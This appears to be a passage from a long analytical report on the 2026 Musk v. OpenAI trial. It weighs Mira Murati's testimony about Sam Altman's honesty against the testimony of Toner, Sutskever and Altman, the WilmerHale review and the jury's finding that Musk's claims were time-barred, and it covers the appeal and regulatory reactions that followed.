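Toner's testimony supports Murati's criticism of Altman, but Toner was scathing about Murati. She said that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. Toner thought that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also said that Murati was then "totally uninterested in telling her team" that her conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal.

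Murati's messages from that weekend show that she was trying to bring Altman back, so "passive" isn't quite right. She was passive only about defending the decision to OpenAI's staff, which Toner wanted her to do.

Toner also has a reason to stress Murati's failure, because the alternative is to blame the directors. They chose an interim chief executive whose support they badly needed, apparently without making sure that they had it. Murati's condition was that they first "legitimize" the decision. Toner's answer was that Murati had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". Toner had a point, since few people could have explained the problems with Altman to the staff better than Murati. But it was the directors' decision, and they couldn't reasonably expect Murati to take responsibility for it.

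Sutskever's trial testimony makes Murati's silence look worse. He said he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". That doesn't mean she agreed, but she can hardly have thought her screenshots would be used only to review Altman's performance. Sutskever's account makes it harder to believe that the dismissal surprised her, though she may not have known the date or expected the directors to handle it as they did.

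Murati doesn't seem to have answered Toner publicly. In the testimony that reporters quoted, she came closest when she complained about the directors' process. That complaint would be a reason not to defend their decision, but it doesn't explain why she kept her own part in it from her team.

These two witnesses think so poorly of each other's conduct that they probably didn't coordinate their testimony to hurt Altman. But they had already shared their information in the fall of 2023, when they were on better terms.

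## Altman's answer, OpenAI's defence and the verdict

Altman took the stand on May 12, six days after the jury watched Murati's video. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so," Bloomberg Government reported. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth, and Altman said there had surely been times in his life when he had not. When Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, Altman said, "I have heard people say that."

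Altman conceded very little. Almost nobody could truthfully swear that they had never lied, and if Altman had tried, Molo could have proved him wrong. He could hardly deny that people had called him a liar either, since the jury had heard from some of them over the previous two weeks. His second answer was about his whole life, whereas Murati's similar-sounding "Not always" was about how he treated her at work.

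### Did Altman answer Murati?

In the testimony that reporters quoted, Altman's closest response to Murati was a general denial. Ortutay and O'Brien write that he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and quote him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." That covers Murati, Sutskever and the former directors together, but it doesn't address anything specific that Murati said, such as whether he had undermined her or what he had told her about the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo.

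Molo may not have asked Altman about these things in any detail. He cited Murati's testimony during the cross-examination, as Axios reported, but he also cited many other people's, so Altman could respond to his accusers as a group. Asking Altman which lawyer had told him that the model didn't need a review would have been risky, because if he had named one, Musk's side would have lost its best example in front of the jury.

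Altman's silence about GPT-4 Turbo is only weak evidence that Murati was right. OpenAI's lawyers could have asked him about it, and if he had a good explanation, this was his best chance to give it under oath. There is no report that he did. But the lawyers also had reasons not to ask. The question would have reminded jurors of an embarrassing story, and the answer might have forced OpenAI to disclose confidential legal advice.

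### The case for Altman

OpenAI could win without showing that anything Murati said was false. Musk had to prove that his donations had created a charitable trust and that the defendants had breached it. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said no testimony or document showed any restrictions on Musk's donations, or any commitment by OpenAI's leaders to keep the business a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Murati couldn't help Musk on these points because she joined OpenAI after he had left.

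Altman's defenders can use Murati's own testimony to defend his honesty. She said her complaints were about management, and she thought the company might fall apart without him. Her most specific accusation concerns a conversation about a model that went through its safety review anyway, and nobody has published the exact words of that conversation. Several of the other accusations against Altman also trace back to her.

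They could add that a chief executive has thousands of conversations a year, many with ambitious people who want incompatible things. Anyone who collected the worst of them for about a year, without asking the chief executive to explain them, could probably fill a long memo. Altman also answered hostile questions in person in front of the jury, while Murati's answers came from a recording that lawyers had edited.

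This is a very good defense against Musk's claims and a reasonable one against the charge that Altman was unfit to run the company, although the directors also had grievances that didn't come from Murati. It works least well on GPT-4 Turbo, because Murati named a specific statement and a colleague who contradicted it, and fixing the problem afterward didn't make the statement true.

Trial coverage doesn't record what OpenAI's lawyers told the jury about her deposition. Their exhibits, which included the employees' letter and her messages to Nadella, suggest that they wanted jurors to see her as someone who had fought for Altman's return. That would have been sensible, because attacking a former chief technology officer as a liar would have been riskier and would have made it harder for them to use the rest of her testimony.

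### Musk as a competitor

OpenAI's lawyers preferred to attack Musk. In his opening argument, William Savitt, the company's lead lawyer, told jurors, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). That sentence contained both of OpenAI's main themes, that Musk was suing for business reasons and had waited too long.

Plenty of evidence supported the first theme. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024. In 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, which he said should never have become a business. OpenAI had also filed counterclaims accusing him of a "years-long harassment campaign", and Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed them to go forward, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

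Three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. The letter came from Jason Kwon, the executive who, by Murati's account, had contradicted Altman about the safety review. Kwon was willing to speak publicly for OpenAI against Musk, but he doesn't seem to have commented publicly on GPT-4 Turbo.

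Altman made the same argument from the stand. He attributed Musk's conduct to jealousy and said that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI. Musk's lawyer objected, and the judge struck the remark from the record. Some reports quote the remark without mentioning that it was struck.

Musk's promise to give any award to OpenAI's charitable arm showed that he wasn't after the money, but a competitor could still gain a great deal from removing Altman and undoing OpenAI's corporate structure.

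Still, Musk's motives have little to do with whether Murati told the truth. Like Musk, she has a company that competes with Altman's, and if business rivalry is a reason to doubt a witness, that is a better reason to doubt her than Musk's lawsuit. By the same standard, Altman's testimony also deserves some doubt, because he stood to lose his job at a company that investors valued at $852 billion.

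### The WilmerHale investigation

Outside court, OpenAI has mainly answered questions about Altman's honesty by pointing to the WilmerHale investigation. The judge barred OpenAI's witnesses from presenting it to the jury as an independent inquiry that cleared him.

After Altman's return, a special committee led by two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, had the law firm WilmerHale review the events behind his dismissal. OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024. It said the firm had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI gave him back his board seat on the day of the announcement.

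"Did not mandate removal" is an easy standard to meet. Very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, though it can usually do so for almost any reason. WilmerHale could have reached the same conclusion whether Altman had been completely honest with the directors or had misled them several times. The firm also found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, which let it avoid saying that they had been wrong.

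The summary agrees with Murati's testimony on two points. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety. Murati likewise said that her own complaint wasn't about safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and Murati said that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

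OpenAI published a short summary but no written report. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In their Economist article that May, they complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not released a report to employees, the press or the public.

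Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They pointed to the number of interviews and documents, rejected the two women's account, and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and "consistently collegial with his management team". Murati was on that team for all six months, and she later testified that the problems with Altman had continued after he came back. Taylor and Summers may have missed something, or she may have been too hard on him. She was in a better position to know how he treated his executives, because she reported to him, while Taylor and Summers supervised him and people tend to behave well in front of their supervisors.

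The critics have the stronger argument. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to keep some of the material private, such as protecting employees who had spoken in confidence and preserving its right to keep legal advice secret. But it could have published WilmerHale's findings on individual accusations without names or quotations. WilmerHale could probably have questioned Murati, Altman and Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and compared their answers with the messages. If it did, OpenAI may have known since early 2024 whether Altman's statement was false. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the episode.

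Altman did apologize that day for how he had treated a former director, evidently Toner. He said that when he had believed she was harming OpenAI, he should have handled it with "more grace and care". He didn't admit to having misled anyone.

### Closing arguments

In closing arguments on May 14, Molo told the jury that the defendants needed it to believe Altman: "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win." Bloomberg's account of the closing arguments doesn't mention Murati, and there is no report of either side quoting her deposition that day. But Molo's argument depended on her and the other former insiders, because they had given the jury its main reasons to distrust Altman.

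He overstated his case, because Musk had the burden of proof. A juror who disbelieved everything Altman said would still have needed evidence that a charitable trust existed. The defendants could also win on timing without relying on Altman, by showing what Musk had known and when.

Eddy asked jurors to "exercise your own judgment about who's telling the truth here." She described Musk as a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said that every other important witness and all the documents supported Altman.

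Eddy overstated her claim too. Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had all given testimony that conflicted with Altman's description of himself as honest, and they were surely important witnesses. Her claim is more defensible if she meant only Musk's donations and the negotiations of 2017. On that subject, even Sutskever, one of Altman's harshest critics, had backed OpenAI.

Both lawyers asked the jury to choose between two men, but that choice didn't fit the law or the evidence very well. Near the end of the trial, Savitt and Molo argued over whether Molo had to correct a misstatement, and Molo said it was ironic to focus on that instead of Altman's alleged lying. The judge told him, "Mr. Molo, this entire trial is a giant irony," according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

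### The verdict

The jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses. They began deliberating on Monday, May 18, and took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about the statute of limitations and did not decide the allegations themselves, The Decoder (2026) reported.

According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk happened before a cutoff date, which was August 5, 2021 for the first claim, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders on August 5, 2024, which implies a limit of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The third date is three years before he added Microsoft to the suit in November 2024. News reports that mention a single three-year limit are simplifying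 slightly.

Musk's best argument on timing was that the largest change, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, came after all three dates. But he had known about the for-profit subsidiary since 2019, and the jurors evidently thought he knew enough to sue well before that investment.

Murati's testimony could not have helped Musk much on this point. Her written complaints date from September 30, 2022, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo from the autumn of 2023, both after the last of the three dates. To excuse the delay, Musk needed evidence that Altman had misled him personally before then. A juror could believe everything Murati said about Altman and still find that Musk should have sued by 2022.

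For the same reason, the verdict doesn't show whether she was right. The jurors may have thought Altman was a liar, or an honest man with resentful former colleagues, or they may never have discussed his honesty. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that the jury "never reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer." Even Savitt acknowledged that the decision left open whether his clients had stayed true to OpenAI's mission.

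Musk wrote on X that "Altman & Brockman did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it. This misreads the verdict, as does saying that the jury cleared them. The jury found that Musk's claim came too late, which doesn't establish whether it was otherwise sound.

The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims as untimely. DW (2026) reported her saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", which was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties failed along with the main one. The dismissal also ended a second phase of the trial, already under way, on how much money the defendants might owe. In her reported remarks, the judge didn't comment on Altman's honesty, and she had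 no need to once the claims were out of time.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Molo told the judge, "Our intention is to appeal." The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because "creating a precedent to loot charities is incredibly destructive".

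Musk's appeal doesn't look likely to succeed. The judge suggested he might face an uphill battle, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts quite readily correct legal errors but rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said such rulings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance" because the deadline is usually a clear rule. Musk would do better to argue that the judge explained the law wrongly to the jury or excluded evidence about his reasons for waiting.

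Musk also faced a procedural obstacle to appealing, because the trial covered only three of his many claims and a party normally has to wait until the trial court has dealt with the whole case. Molo therefore planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal early. The claims still open included OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and Musk's antitrust allegations, which could lead to a second trial. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that the trial had shown "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", which is a bad sign for Musk's allegation that OpenAI has stifled competition.

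The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on the verdict by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the judge gave Molo his permission. In August, xAI asked the same court to revive a separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of poaching xAI's engineers to obtain trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). That lawsuit is easy to confuse with this one, but it does not concern OpenAI's charitable mission or Murati's deposition.

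If Musk won on appeal, the case would probably return to Oakland to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. Murati's testimony would then matter again, and either side might call her in person. If he loses, this lawsuit will never produce a ruling on what she said. An antitrust trial would be a poor substitute, because her complaints about Altman's management have little to do with competition.

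### Effects outside the courtroom

Several public officials pressured Altman or OpenAI in the weeks around the testimony, but there is no report that any of them relied on Murati.

On May 8, two days after the jury watched Murati's recorded testimony, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about an investigation into conflicts of interest. The committee was concerned about nonprofits' money going into startups in which an executive or director might hold a stake. Semafor links the inquiry to a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had wanted OpenAI to back companies he had personally invested in, though the timing might suggest a connection to Murati's testimony.

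A group of state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, raised similar concerns with the Securities and Exchange Commission on May 12, the day Altman testified. They wanted the agency to scrutinize OpenAI's filings for its planned stock market listing especially closely. In their letter, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", Columbia Gorge News reported. Molo had questioned Altman about some of the same kinds of dealings, including OpenAI's business with the fusion company Helion. The attorneys general were challenging Altman's character, but Murati's reported testimony wasn't about his investments.

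EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, cited the trial when it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI complete its restructuring, in light of new evidence about "potential governance failures". Its announcement, in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), is dated May 6, so Murati's video can hardly have prompted it. But parts of her deposition had been public for months, and the coalition could have known about them.

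Later legal actions had less connection to her testimony. In June, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, health data and how ChatGPT treats children, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Florida named Altman personally in a lawsuit that month, but it grew out of a criminal investigation connected to a shooting at Florida State University.

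Investors don't seem to have reacted either. OpenAI confidentially filed for its stock market listing within weeks of the verdict, at a possible valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The verdict had removed the risk that a court would dismiss Altman or break up the company, and investors probably cared more about that than about how Altman had treated his executives three years earlier. Most of the accusations were also already known by then.

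OpenAI's directors had the most direct power to act on Murati's testimony. They could have asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or published more of what WilmerHale found. There is no report that they did either, and Altman was still chief executive in October. Their chairman, who had led the committee that oversaw the WilmerHale review, had told the jury that Altman was forthright with the board. No separate group of directors exists to review the matter again, because the boards of the nonprofit and the company it oversees are identical except for one person.
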